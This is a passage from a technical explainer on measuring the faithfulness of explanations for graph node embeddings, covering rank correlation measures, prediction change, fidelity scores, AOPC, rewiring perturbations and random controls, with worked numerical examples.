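Some feature-importance methods give negative scores to features that push an output down. Suppose the reference order is A, B, C and an explanation gives them scores of −0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Rho is 1 if the explanation's features are ranked by absolute value, but −0.5 if they are ranked by signed value, because A then comes last. *Uncertainty Gating* ranks features by absolute value, which makes sense for measuring how much each feature matters. But this ranking treats scores of −0.9 and 0.9 for A as the same, even though they imply opposite effects on the output. GRAPH-wGD and bridgeness avoid the problem because neither can be negative.

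### Agreement through a shared cause

Because bridgeness overlaps with degree, a score can correlate highly with bridgeness just by tracking degree. If half of every node's edges led to other clusters, ranking nodes by degree would give a rho of 1 with bridgeness while using no information about the clusters.

A partial rank correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for the shared cause. If x is the explanation, y the reference and z the degree, it equals

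ρ_xy·z = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √[(1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²)].

The partial correlation is equivalent to fitting a straight line to predict each set of ranks from the degree ranks, then correlating the residuals. For example, suppose an explanation has a rho of 0.60 with bridgeness and 0.75 with degree, and bridgeness has a rho of 0.80 with degree. The numerator is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0, so no agreement remains after controlling for degree. Another explanation has the same rho of 0.60 with bridgeness but only 0.30 with degree. Its partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.24)/0.572 = 0.63, so degree does not explain its agreement with the reference.

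The adjustment removes only the part of the relationship that is a straight line in the ranks, and it is undefined if either ranking matches the degree ranking exactly. Degree may also be a real reason why a node shapes the embedding. Park and Neville point out that DeepWalk relies heavily on high-degree nodes. A low partial correlation therefore means that the explanation agrees with the reference mainly where degree would have agreed too, but the explanation may still be faithful. The role of degree is easiest to judge when a researcher reports the correlation with and without the adjustment.

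### Testing only some of the nodes

A correlation for all the nodes can differ greatly from the correlation for a subset. Suppose an explanation ranks the six nodes C, B, A, F, E, D. For all six, Σd² = 16 and rho is 0.543, because the explanation correctly separates the top three from the bottom three. But the order is reversed within A, B and C and within D, E and F, so rho is −1 for each group.

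Park and Neville include only the 40% of nodes with the highest degrees, which can raise or lower the correlation. This removes poorly connected nodes whose order may be mostly noise, but it also removes the easy comparisons between hubs and nodes with hardly any edges. It can also exclude nodes that have few edges but high bridgeness.

The shortcut formula works on a subset of nodes only after the researcher ranks them again, starting from 1. If A, C and F kept ranks 1, 3 and 6, the formula would give the wrong answer.

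### Confidence intervals

An approximate interval for rho uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the estimate's distribution is closer to normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

The standard error of z is approximately √(1.06/(n − 3)). To get a 95% confidence interval, the researcher goes 1.96 standard errors above and below z and converts the two ends back to correlations.

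Park and Neville report a rho of 0.683 for GRAPH-wGD with DeepWalk on the karate-club network, with a p-value below 0.05 from a t-test. The club has 34 members, so their 40% rule leaves about 14 nodes. Fisher's z is then 0.835 with a standard error of 0.310, which gives a 95% interval for rho from 0.22 to 0.89. The test is evidence against zero correlation, but the data are compatible with anything from weak to very strong agreement. With 1,900 nodes, even a rho of 0.05 would have a p-value below 0.05.

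These calculations assume that the nodes are independent samples, but nodes in the same graph are not. An edge between two clusters raises the bridgeness of the nodes at both ends. Neighbours' vectors are learned from many of the same walks, and one clustering mistake can change the reference scores of a whole group. For 1,900 independent nodes and a rho of 0.39, the interval would run from 0.35 to 0.43. If dependence reduced the effective sample size to 190, it would run from 0.26 to 0.51. The effective sample size can't be calculated from n alone. Shuffling the ranks at random to get a p-value doesn't correct for the dependence, because shuffling also removes the dependence between neighbours.

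It is also unclear what a confidence interval for rho refers to if the researcher has ranked every node in the graph, since there is no larger set of nodes to generalise to. It is often more useful to know how much rho would change with another training run, clustering or graph, which researchers can estimate by repeating those steps and reporting the spread. Park and Neville averaged their results over three random choices of training and validation nodes, but only Greedy, LIME, GNNExplainer and GENI use those nodes, so the averaging does not show how stable GRAPH-wGD's correlation is.

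Fisher's method also becomes unreliable with very few nodes or many ties, and it fails when rho is 1 or −1, because z is then infinite.

### Other ways to compare rankings

Maurice Kendall introduced his tau in 1938. It looks at every pair of nodes and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings (C) and how many are in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

X and Y each reverse one of 15 pairs, so both have a tau of (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. Tau therefore doesn't solve the problem of equal weights, but it reduces the effect of a single large error. Swapping A and F gives a tau of −0.20, compared with a rho of −0.43. The tau-b version handles ties by replacing the denominator with √[(P − T_R)(P − T_S)], where P is the number of pairs and T_R and T_S are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

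Weighted versions of tau make errors near the top more expensive. Vigna credits Shieh with one of the first general proposals, and Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson with a version based on average precision, a measure from search-engine research. His own version allows ties. Without ties, it is

τ_w = (C_w − D_w) / (C_w + D_w),

where C_w and D_w are the total weights of the pairs in the same and opposite orders. A pair at places a and b has weight 1/a + 1/b. The error in X has weight 1/2 + 1/3 and the error in Y has weight 1/5 + 1/6, so X scores 0.864 and Y scores 0.940. The places can come from the reference, or the researcher can average the results from using each ranking in turn.

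On Wikipedia, the weighting lowered the agreement between closeness and harmonic centrality from 0.92 to 0.28 and raised the agreement between incoming links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95. Both changes fit what Vigna saw in the top 20 lists, but he had no independent measure of how similar the rankings were. The results also depend heavily on the choice of weights. With weights that fell more slowly, the agreement between incoming links and PageRank was 0.76, almost the same as for ordinary tau, and with weights that fell more quickly it was 1.00.

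Spearman's rho can be weighted too. Iman and Conover studied a version that replaces each rank i with its Savage score, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, before computing the correlation. For six nodes, the scores are 2.45, 1.45, 0.95, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17, so the gaps are larger near the top. The correlation is then 0.930 for X and 0.989 for Y.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO), which doesn't require complete rankings. At each depth d, A_d is the share of the top d nodes that the two rankings have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares:

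RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d,

where the sum runs over all depths and p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. This is useful when an explanation lists only its most important nodes. With complete rankings, however, the overlap is always total once d reaches n, so RBO cannot reach −1 or even 0. If p is 0.9, reversing all six nodes still gives an RBO of 0.68. If p is 0.5, it gives 0.09.

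The simplest alternative is top-k overlap, the number of nodes shared by the two top-k lists divided by k. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared nodes by the number of distinct nodes across both lists. With k = 2, X has an overlap of 1/2 and a Jaccard index of 1/3, while Y scores 1 on both. With k = 3, X also scores 1 on both, because its top three include B and C. A random ranking has an expected overlap of k/n, so for a given k, the same overlap is more impressive in a larger graph.

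| Measure | X | Y | Reversed order | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.943 | 0.943 | −1 | None of those above |
| Kendall's tau | 0.867 | 0.867 | −1 | Sensitivity to one large error |
| Rho with Savage scores | 0.930 | 0.989 | −0.831 | Equal weight at top and bottom |
| Weighted tau | 0.864 | 0.940 | −1 | Equal weight, with ties allowed |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.994 | 0.088 | Equal weight and incomplete rankings |
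| Top-2 overlap | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | Noise among low-ranked nodes |
| Top-2 Jaccard index | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | Noise among low-ranked nodes |

None of these measures corrects for degree or makes the reference scores more trustworthy. Overlap measures can also be too strict when two items carry nearly the same information. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining models with correlated features, reports a separate Jaccard index for groups of interchangeable features. It also notes that the top features can match well while the rest of the ranking does not, so an overlap score cannot replace a score for the whole ranking.

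### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested whether SHAP gives the same explanation when rerun on the same model and input. SHAP fills in missing features with values from a sample of background cases, so a new sample can change the scores. The researchers ran SHAP five times, with 100 background cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. For each comparison measure, they set a threshold using simulated random explanations.

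On a loan dataset with ten features, the distance between the two sets of scores exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons. The Jaccard index for the top three features showed too much disagreement in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the background cases were chosen. The explanations were stable when judged by distance, but a borrower who asked for the three main reasons for a decision could often have received different answers. Even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs with random samples for one neural network.

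The choice of measure also mattered when Hwang and colleagues compared explanations with reference SHAP scores, which were computed with the full training data as background. They tested a version of SHAP that summarises the background cases as cluster centres. Its average distance from the reference was below the threshold for every model, but its top three features differed too much from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which come from simulations whose settings the researchers chose. A stricter distance threshold would have narrowed the gap between the two measures' results.

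The choice between rho and tau usually matters less. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) ranks training examples by how much they contribute to a model, and checks whether the ranking depends on how the model's performance is measured. When it replaced tau with rho, the datasets that had low correlations still did. This is expected, because both measures use the whole order and weight its parts equally.

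*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses only top-k measures to assess the stability of feature rankings, on the grounds that researchers care most about the top features. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who plans to rewire the top 50 nodes of a graph. The overlap at k = 50 shows how many of those nodes are also in the reference's top 50, and it requires only the same two rankings as rho.

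## How downstream prediction change is computed

Unlike top-k overlap, prediction change (PC) involves perturbing the nodes that an explanation ranks highest. To compute it, the researcher:

1. trains the embedding model on the original graph, which gives an embedding W
2. trains a classifier on the vectors and labels of some nodes, and records its predicted probabilities for a separate set of test nodes
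3. takes the q highest-ranked nodes in the explanation, known as the top-q set
4. perturbs all of these nodes together, for instance by rewiring their edges
5. retrains or reruns the embedding model on the changed graph, which gives a new embedding W′
6. predicts the test nodes' labels again from W′ and averages the changes in probability.

Park and Neville used the 40% of nodes with the highest degrees as test nodes, as they did for rank correlation, and drew training and validation nodes at random from the rest. Their classifier was a two-layer neural network with twice as many hidden units as labels, which meant 80 hidden units for the Wikipedia network. They rewired the top 3%, 5% and 7% of nodes. Rewiring a node removed half of its edges to other clusters, although their theorems assume that it removes all of them. The classifier learned only from nodes with fewer edges than the test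 nodes, so its probabilities may be less reliable for hubs than for nodes like those it was trained on.

In the last step, the researcher can either keep the old classifier or train a new one on W′. Keeping it makes sense for an encoder such as GraphSAGE, whose weights stay the same. Retraining DeepWalk can rotate the whole embedding, so the old classifier could change its predictions even if the nodes' relative positions stayed the same. A new classifier avoids this problem, but some of the measured change may then come from the classifier rather than the embedding. Park and Neville don't say which they did.

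### The formula and a worked example

Let p_i(c) be the probability that the classifier gives class c for test node i before the perturbation, and p′_i(c) the probability afterwards. With n test nodes, Park and Neville's formula is

PC = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_c |p_i(c) − p′_i(c)|.

Suppose there are two classes and three test nodes. The table gives the probability of the first class for each node.

| Test node | Original | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
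|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Any probability one class loses goes to the other, so the formula counts each difference twice. Both perturbations have a PC of 0.267, the first from (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3 and the second from (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3. But only the first changes a predicted label, that of node 2. The second perturbation makes the classifier more confident about node 3, whose probability of belonging to the second class rises from 0.8 to 1.

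If each node's probabilities add up to 1, PC can range from 0 to 2, however many classes there are. Some classifiers instead give a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, which suits data where a node can have several labels. The maximum is then the number of labels, or 40 for the Wikipedia network. Park and Neville report values of up to 43.14 on that network without giving a unit, so they must have rescaled them, perhaps to percentages.

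The average also doesn't show how the changes are distributed. With 100 test nodes, a PC of 0.2 could mean that every node's probabilities shifted by a total of 0.2, or that ten nodes' probabilities shifted by the maximum of 2 and the other 90 nodes' stayed the same.

### Signed drops and flipped labels

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives formulas for several related measures. One is the signed drop in the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. If ŷ_i is that class for node i, the average drop is

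(1/n) Σ_i [p_i(ŷ_i) − p′_i(ŷ_i)].

Another is the share of nodes whose predicted label changes. A third measure uses the absolute change in the originally predicted class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a version of it called prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds random noise to the highest-ranked features. The four measures give these results for the worked example:

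| Measure | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Absolute change in the predicted class | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Signed drop in the predicted class | 0.133 | 0 |
| Share of labels flipped | 0.333 | 0 |

The signed drop is zero for the second perturbation because node 1's loss of 0.2 cancels node 3's gain of 0.2. Whether they should cancel depends on what the explanation is meant to show. If it is meant to identify nodes that support the predictions, node 3's gain is evidence against it, but if it is meant only to identify nodes the embedding depends on, a gain is as informative as a loss. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should settle what the explanation is meant to show, in the setting where people will use it, before choosing among such measures. GRAPH-wGD's scores have no sign, so absolute changes suit them better.

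With more than two classes, PC also detects changes in the probabilities that don't change the predicted class. If a node's probabilities go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the predicted class stays the same, but the node adds 0.6 to the sum in PC.

Counting flipped labels is the easiest measure to understand but the least sensitive. It ignores a fall in predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.55 but counts one from 0.51 to 0.49.

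### Removing the named elements or keeping only them

Fidelity-plus is the signed drop after removing the elements that an explanation names. Fidelity-minus is the drop after removing everything else. If f is the probability of the originally predicted class, G the full input and S the named elements, then for each input

fidelity-plus = f(G) − f(G without S),

fidelity-minus = f(G) − f(S alone).

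A good explanation should have a high fidelity-plus and a low fidelity-minus. According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), fidelity-plus measures whether the elements named in the explanation are necessary for the prediction, and fidelity-minus measures whether they are sufficient. Researchers in language processing call these measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. PC resembles fidelity-plus, but it uses absolute changes in every class and usually rewires nodes instead of removing them.

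The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features that gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when all four are present. Three explanations each name two of the features:

| Named features | Probability without them | Fidelity-plus | Probability with only them | Fidelity-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
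| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The pair of features 3 and 4 scores best on fidelity-plus, and the pair 2 and 3 scores best on fidelity-minus. The pair 1 and 2 scores worst on both, although these features have the largest effects when removed one at a time (0.60 and 0.15, compared with 0.10 for feature 3 and 0.05 for feature 4). A ranking that perfectly matched the single-feature effects would therefore appear the least faithful of the three.

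The 2020 survey tested explanations of a classifier trained on BA-2Motifs, a dataset of artificial graphs that contain either a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes. Each explanation selected 30% of the input. A method called PGExplainer had the best fidelity-minus, at 0.023, but its fidelity-plus was only 0.113, compared with 0.490 for a random selection. The parts PGExplainer selected were almost enough for the prediction by themselves, yet removing them changed the prediction much less than removing a random 30%. This may be partly because removal leaves unnatural graphs. On the same dataset, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that fidelity-plus was highest when an explanation lacked half of the true pattern's edges.

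The 2022 survey also gives a characterisation score, which combines the two measures:

2 × F₊ × (1 − F₋) / [F₊ + (1 − F₋)],

where F₊ is fidelity-plus and F₋ is fidelity-minus. In the four-feature example, it is 0.09 for features 1 and 2, 0.48 for 2 and 3, and 0.46 for 3 and 4. This gives a single winner, but only by assuming that necessity and sufficiency matter equally.

Fidelity-minus is harder to apply to global explanations of node embeddings. If a researcher kept only the top 3% of nodes, DeepWalk would have no walks through most of the test nodes and could not learn useful vectors for them.

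### Averaging over several sizes of set

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines the results for several values of q. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used it to test heatmaps of the image regions that matter most to a classifier. The procedure perturbs the regions one after another, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If x_k is the image after k steps and L is the number of steps, then

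AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x_0) − f(x_k)],

where k runs from 0 to L. The result is then averaged over all the images.

Suppose a prediction starts at 0.9 and depends on three features, whose removal lowers it by 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Removing them in that order gives total drops of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.275. In the reverse order, the total drops are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and AOPC is 0.125. Removing all three at once would lower the prediction by 0.4 for both rankings.

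*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the zero at the start and divides by the number of steps, which gives 0.367 and 0.167 instead. The two explanations stay in the same order, but scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

AOPC also depends on the model. Edin and colleagues give two linear models the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and both output 1. The first has coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct ranking has an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second because the second relies mostly on one feature. On a set of short reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another.

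To correct for differences in the range of possible AOPC values, normalization subtracts the lowest possible AOPC for the model and input, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. The possible values range from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first linear model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. An AOPC of 0.70 therefore becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.25 = 0.80 for the first model and (0.70 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.64 for the second.

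The same problem arises when comparing the PC of an explanation of DeepWalk with that of an explanation of LINE, since one model may react more to any rewiring. But the correction would be far too slow for node embeddings. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order, and 12 features already have 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues' faster search keeps only the most promising orders at each step, but keeping five orders with 4,777 nodes would still require retraining the embedding on the order of 100 million times.

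### Testing feature explanations with TACENR

Papanikou and Pitoura used AOPC to evaluate TACENR, their method for explaining a node's vector in terms of features. They knew of no other method that explains a whole vector in this way, so they compared a supervised version of TACENR with four methods that explain a classifier's predictions: GraphLIME, GNNExplainer, GraphSVX and COMPINEX. To make the comparison fair, they limited TACENR to node attributes, such as the words in a paper.

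The experiment tested explanations of three kinds of graph neural network (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) on 200 randomly sampled nodes. The datasets included three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and a protein interaction network (PPI). For each explanation, the attributes were perturbed in order of importance, and the drop in the predicted class's probability was averaged up to each rank. A random ranking served as a baseline.

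All the methods beat the random ranking on most datasets. TACENR had the highest curve in most cases, often alongside GNNExplainer or GraphSVX, while COMPINEX often did poorly. On PPI, and especially with GAT, no method was clearly better than random beyond the first few attributes. Papanikou and Pitoura plot these results as curves but give no table of AOPC values, so it is hard to judge how large TACENR's advantage was or whether it would hold for another sample of 200 nodes.

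In a second test, Papanikou and Pitoura added random features to see which methods would wrongly identify them as important. They gave each node ten such features in the citation networks and three in PPI, drawn from the same distribution as the real attributes. They then retrained the models and counted the random features in each explanation. TACENR and COMPINEX included the fewest, often close to zero. Most methods included more on PPI than on the citation networks.

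A low count of meaningless features is easier to get when there are many real ones. Cora has 1,433 real features and 10 meaningless ones, so ten features chosen at random would include an average of 10 × 10/1,443 = 0.07 meaningless ones. For PPI, with 50 real features and 3 meaningless ones, the average would be 10 × 3/53 = 0.57. A method can also avoid meaningless features without finding the most important real ones, which may be why COMPINEX did well on this test and poorly on AOPC.

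The test also assumes that the retrained networks ignored the random features. On Cora this is plausible, because test accuracy changed by no more than 0.01. But GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on PubMed and from 0.84 to 0.71 on PPI, and GCN's fell from 0.84 to 0.70 on PPI. If these networks relied on the random features, a faithful explanation would have included those features and scored worse.

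Both tests concern supervised networks. The version of TACENR that Papanikou and Pitoura tested gives extra weight to the coordinates that most increase the predicted class's probability, which should help it on AOPC. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the version for unsupervised embeddings, which has no predicted class to use.

### What makes prediction change useful

PC needs no reference ranking, so it avoids the problem of choosing one. It also measures something users of the classifier care about. If a library uses an embedding to sort papers by subject, PC measures how much the sorting depends on the papers that an explanation names, which rho with bridgeness does not.

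Unlike Spearman's rho, PC can also evaluate explanations that don't rank nodes. For example, it can compare an unordered set of 50 nodes with the top 50 from GRAPH-wGD.

### How the number of perturbed nodes affects the score

A larger top-q set usually changes the prediction more, whether or not the explanation is good. *Zorro* points out that an explanation that includes the entire input gets the maximum fidelity-plus. The 2020 survey therefore recommends comparing explanations that include the same percentage of the input.

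Even with equal sizes, which explanation scores higher can depend on q. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, one explanation ranks feature 1 first and feature 2 second, and another ranks feature 3 first and feature 4 second. The first explanation scores higher than the second with q = 1 (0.60 to 0.10) but lower with q = 2 (0.70 to 0.95).

PC doesn't always rise with q. When Park and Neville rewired the nodes with the highest bridgeness in the Wikipedia network, PC for DeepWalk was 2.03 at 3% of nodes, 1.65 at 5% and 1.84 at 7%. Rewiring more nodes may have reversed some of the earlier changes, or the differences may partly be noise from retraining.

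The score can be compared with the score for a random set of the same size. *MEGAN* (2022), which introduces a graph neural network that explains its own predictions, makes this comparison for regression, where fidelity has no natural maximum. It measures each explanation's fidelity relative to the average for ten random selections of the same size. For DeepWalk, this would require retraining the embedding ten more times for each value of q.

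### The classifier's calibration and the choice of labels

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Park and Neville warn that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. They raise this as a problem for the Greedy method, but PC uses the same kind of probabilities.

Poor calibration can change which explanation scores higher. Many two-class classifiers compute a score z and convert it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose rewiring one explanation's nodes moves two test nodes from z = 2 to z = 1, while rewiring another's moves a single test node from 0.5 to −0.5. The total changes in probability across both classes, before dividing by the number of test nodes, are 0.60 for the first explanation and 0.49 for the second. If an overconfident classifier triples every z,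 the totals become 0.18 and 1.27. The embeddings and predicted labels are unchanged, but the second explanation now appears much more faithful.

PC also depends on the labels. Suppose that rewiring some bloggers merges a cluster of football fans with a cluster of tennis fans. PC could be large if the classifier predicts which sport each blogger writes about, but close to zero if both clusters have the label "sport", even though the embedding has changed just as much.

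Researchers must also decide whether to track the probability of the predicted label or the true one, a choice that matters most when the classifier is often wrong. *GInX-Eval* defines fidelity as the absolute change in the probability of the true label. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. If a perturbation changes them to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the predicted label changes from the first class to the second and the node contributes 0.8 to the sum in PC, but fidelity is zero.

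### Order within the top-q set

PC does not depend on how an explanation ranks the nodes within the top-q set. If an explanation names Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the researcher rewires all three together, PC is the same for all six orders. The order of the nodes outside the set doesn't affect PC either.

Averaging over several values of q, as AOPC does, makes the score depend partly on the order of the nodes. With values of 1, 2 and 3, an explanation scores higher if it puts the most influential of the three nodes first. But the order within the smallest set doesn't affect the average. With Park and Neville's values of 3%, 5% and 7%, the smallest set contains dozens of nodes on the Wikipedia network.

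## How the choice of perturbation affects the score

Prediction change also depends on what the researcher does to the nodes in the top-q set. Suppose an explanation names Ana. The researcher could delete Ana from the graph, delete or rewire some of her edges, or change her features. These perturbations test for different kinds of dependence, so the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

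### What each perturbation tests

| Perturbation | Ana's links to others afterwards | Her degree afterwards | What the change in predictions measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Ana | None | None | Dependence on her presence in the graph |
| Delete her 8 edges to other clusters | 4 | 4 | Dependence on those links and on her degree |
| Swap the ends of those 8 edges with other edges | 12, of which 8 are new | 12 | Dependence on whom she links to |
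| Replace half of those 8 edges with self-loops | 8 | 12 | Dependence on her links between clusters |
| Mask or replace her features | 12 | 12 | Dependence on her attributes |

Deleting Ana's node removes an edge from each of her 12 neighbours, and DeepWalk's walks can no longer reach any neighbour that had no other edges. Ana also no longer has a prediction, so PC can cover only the other nodes.

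Deleting edges keeps Ana in the graph but lowers her degree, so DeepWalk's walks pass through her less often. We can't tell from the score whether the predictions changed for that reason or because she lost those particular links.

Swapping edges keeps every node's degree the same. If Ana has an edge to Ben and Cleo has one to Dev, the researcher replaces these with edges from Ana to Dev and from Cleo to Ben. But this adds two edges that were not in the data, and the predictions may change because of the new edges rather than the removed ones.

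Masking features makes sense only for models that use them, such as GraphSAGE, and the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose one feature is a node's number of edges, which is 12 for Ana and 3 on average. Replacing 12 with 0 makes her look isolated, which is unusual in itself, while replacing it with 3 makes her look typical. Copying a random node's value gives a realistic replacement, but it could be close to 12.

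Models also differ in which perturbations affect them most. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy 12 methods lost when strong random noise was added to the features or half of all edges were deleted at random. LLaGA, which passes graph data to a language model, was more stable under noisy features than under missing edges, while UniGraph2, a pretrained graph model, was more stable under missing edges. DeepWalk, which learns only from edges, lost an average of 9.63 percentage points on four datasets when half the edges were missing. The choice of perturbation could therefore change the result of comparing explanations across models.

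### How Park and Neville rewire edges

Park and Neville use self-loops. Their procedure takes a node and a fraction α, and then:

1. lists the node's neighbours in other clusters
2. draws a random share α of these neighbours
3. removes the edge to each neighbour drawn, and adds a self-loop of the same weight to the node and another to the neighbour.

In the experiments, α is 0.5, so Ana loses 4 of the 8 edges that connect her to other clusters. She gains self-loops with a total weight of 4, which keeps her degree at 12. The four neighbours also keep their degrees.

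A self-loop has a different effect from a deletion. Suppose DeepWalk's walks choose edges in proportion to their weight. Before the rewiring, a walk at Ana has an 8/12 chance of moving to another cluster. Afterwards, it has a 4/12 chance of moving to another cluster and a 4/12 chance of staying at Ana. The chance of moving to any given neighbour in her own cluster remains 1/12. If the researcher had deleted the four edges instead, Ana's degree would have fallen to 8. The chance of leaving the cluster would be 4/8, and the chance of moving to any given neighbour in her own cluster would rise to 1/8. Self-loops therefore weaken Ana's links to other clusters without making a walk more likely to move from her to a neighbour in her own cluster.

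Park and Neville chose this design partly because their proofs depend on it. Their definition of importance and the clustering objective both divide by degrees, and keeping degrees fixed means the rewiring doesn't change these divisors. They expect their results to extend to LINE for the same reason. They also note that an earlier degree-preserving method perturbs the whole graph, which takes time proportional to the number of edges and would probably change which nodes belong to which cluster. Their own method handles one node at a time and takes time at most proportional to the highest degree in the graph.

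### Nodes with high bridgeness lose more edges

The definitions of the perturbation and of bridgeness, a node's number of edges to other clusters, have a consequence for the test. Apart from rounding,

number of edges replaced = α × Bridgeness(v).

Ana loses 4 of her 12 edges. If Ben also has 12 edges but only 2 lead to other clusters, he loses 1. A node with 200 edges inside its own cluster and none outside loses none, so rewiring it leaves the graph unchanged. Any change in predictions then comes from differences between training runs, even if deleting the node would have moved 200 vectors.

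The same applies to sets. Suppose one explanation names three nodes with bridgeness 8, 6 and 6, and another names three with bridgeness 2, 2 and 0. The researcher replaces 10 edges for the first explanation and 2 for the second, so the first perturbation is five times as large. The researcher replaces slightly fewer edges if some of them join two named nodes, because each edge can be replaced only once. Ignoring such shared edges, no set of q nodes loses more edges than the q nodes with the highest bridgeness.

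The test therefore favors explanations that resemble the reference ranking at the top. A high PC could mean that the explanation found nodes on which the embedding depends, or only that the researcher changed more of the graph. PC and rank correlation with bridgeness are also not independent tests, because bridgeness determines the size of the perturbation in the first and the reference order in the second.

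It is unclear how large this advantage is in practice. The Greedy method scores each node by how much predictions change after the same kind of rewiring. If the number of replaced edges decided the outcome, Greedy would rank nodes much as bridgeness does, but the two rankings barely agreed on the Wikipedia and BlogCatalog networks. One possible reason is that some edges matter much more than others. For example, the only edge between two clusters probably matters more than one of several hundred. Another possible reason is that rewiring a single node changes predictions too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs. In that case, the number of edges could still matter a great deal when the researcher rewires dozens of nodes together.

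Other rules would favour other explanations. If the researcher replaced half the edges of each named node, the number replaced would be proportional to degree, and explanations that favour hubs would have the advantage. Replacing exactly two edges per node would replace all the edges of a node with two, but only 1% of the edges of a node with 200.

### Random controls of equal size

Random sets can show how much of a score comes from the size of the perturbation only if they match the explanation in the relevant respects. If the explanation consists of hubs, a random set with the same number of nodes is a weak control, because removing it usually deletes far fewer edges.

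A degree-matched control replaces each named node with a random node of the same degree, or the closest available. This removes the advantage of naming hubs, but the perturbations can still differ in size. Ana and Ben both have 12 edges, but Ana loses 4 and Ben loses 1.

A third control matches the number of edges changed. If the explanation's top-q set loses 10 edges, the researcher replaces 10 random edges between clusters, anywhere in the graph, with self-loops. Suppose the results are as follows:

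| Perturbed set | Edges replaced | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes named by the explanation | 10 | 0.30 |
| Same number of random nodes | 2 | 0.06 |
| Random nodes of the same degree | 4 | 0.15 |
| Random edges between clusters | 10 | 0.27 |

The explanation's PC is five times that of random nodes, but replacing 10 random edges between clusters produces nearly the same change. Only 0.03 of the difference from random nodes therefore depends on which edges the explanation led the researcher to replace.

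The researcher could also match both degree and the number of edges changed, by drawing nodes with the same degree and bridgeness as the named nodes. This would show whether an explanation contains any information beyond those two counts. The researcher can't test the bridgeness ranking itself this way, because every node outside its top-q set has equal or lower bridgeness.

One random set is not enough, since its score could be high or low by luck. With 19 control sets, an explanation no better than the controls would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Park and Neville compare their method with several other rankings, including degree, but not with random sets. Greedy took 214 hours on the Wikipedia network. If it retrained DeepWalk once for each of the 4,777 nodes, each retraining took about 160 seconds, so 19 controls for each of three set sizes would have added only about two and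 a half hours.

### Comparing salient edges with random edges

Guo and colleagues included a random control in their test of explanations, which covered eight methods for learning graph representations and eight node classification datasets. For each test node, they considered only edges within two steps of it. They scored each edge by adding the gradients at its two end nodes, which measure how strongly those nodes' features affect the predicted class. Edges with high scores are called salient.

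They then masked the top 10% of edges and, separately, all the others, and combined the two results into the characterisation score, which is higher for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for a prediction. They subtracted the score for the same number of randomly drawn edges and multiplied the difference by 100. A result of zero means the salient edges were no better than random ones.

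The average over the eight datasets was 31.30 for GFT and 24.26 for GIT, which are both pretrained on several graphs, and 27.23 for GraphSAGE. The other five methods averaged 14.00 or less. The results also varied widely between datasets. GraphSAGE's advantage over random edges was 51.84 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, but 11.97 on CiteSeer. GCN's advantage on CiteSeer was 5.43, with a standard deviation of 5.69 over five training runs, which makes it doubtful that the salient edges were better than random ones there.

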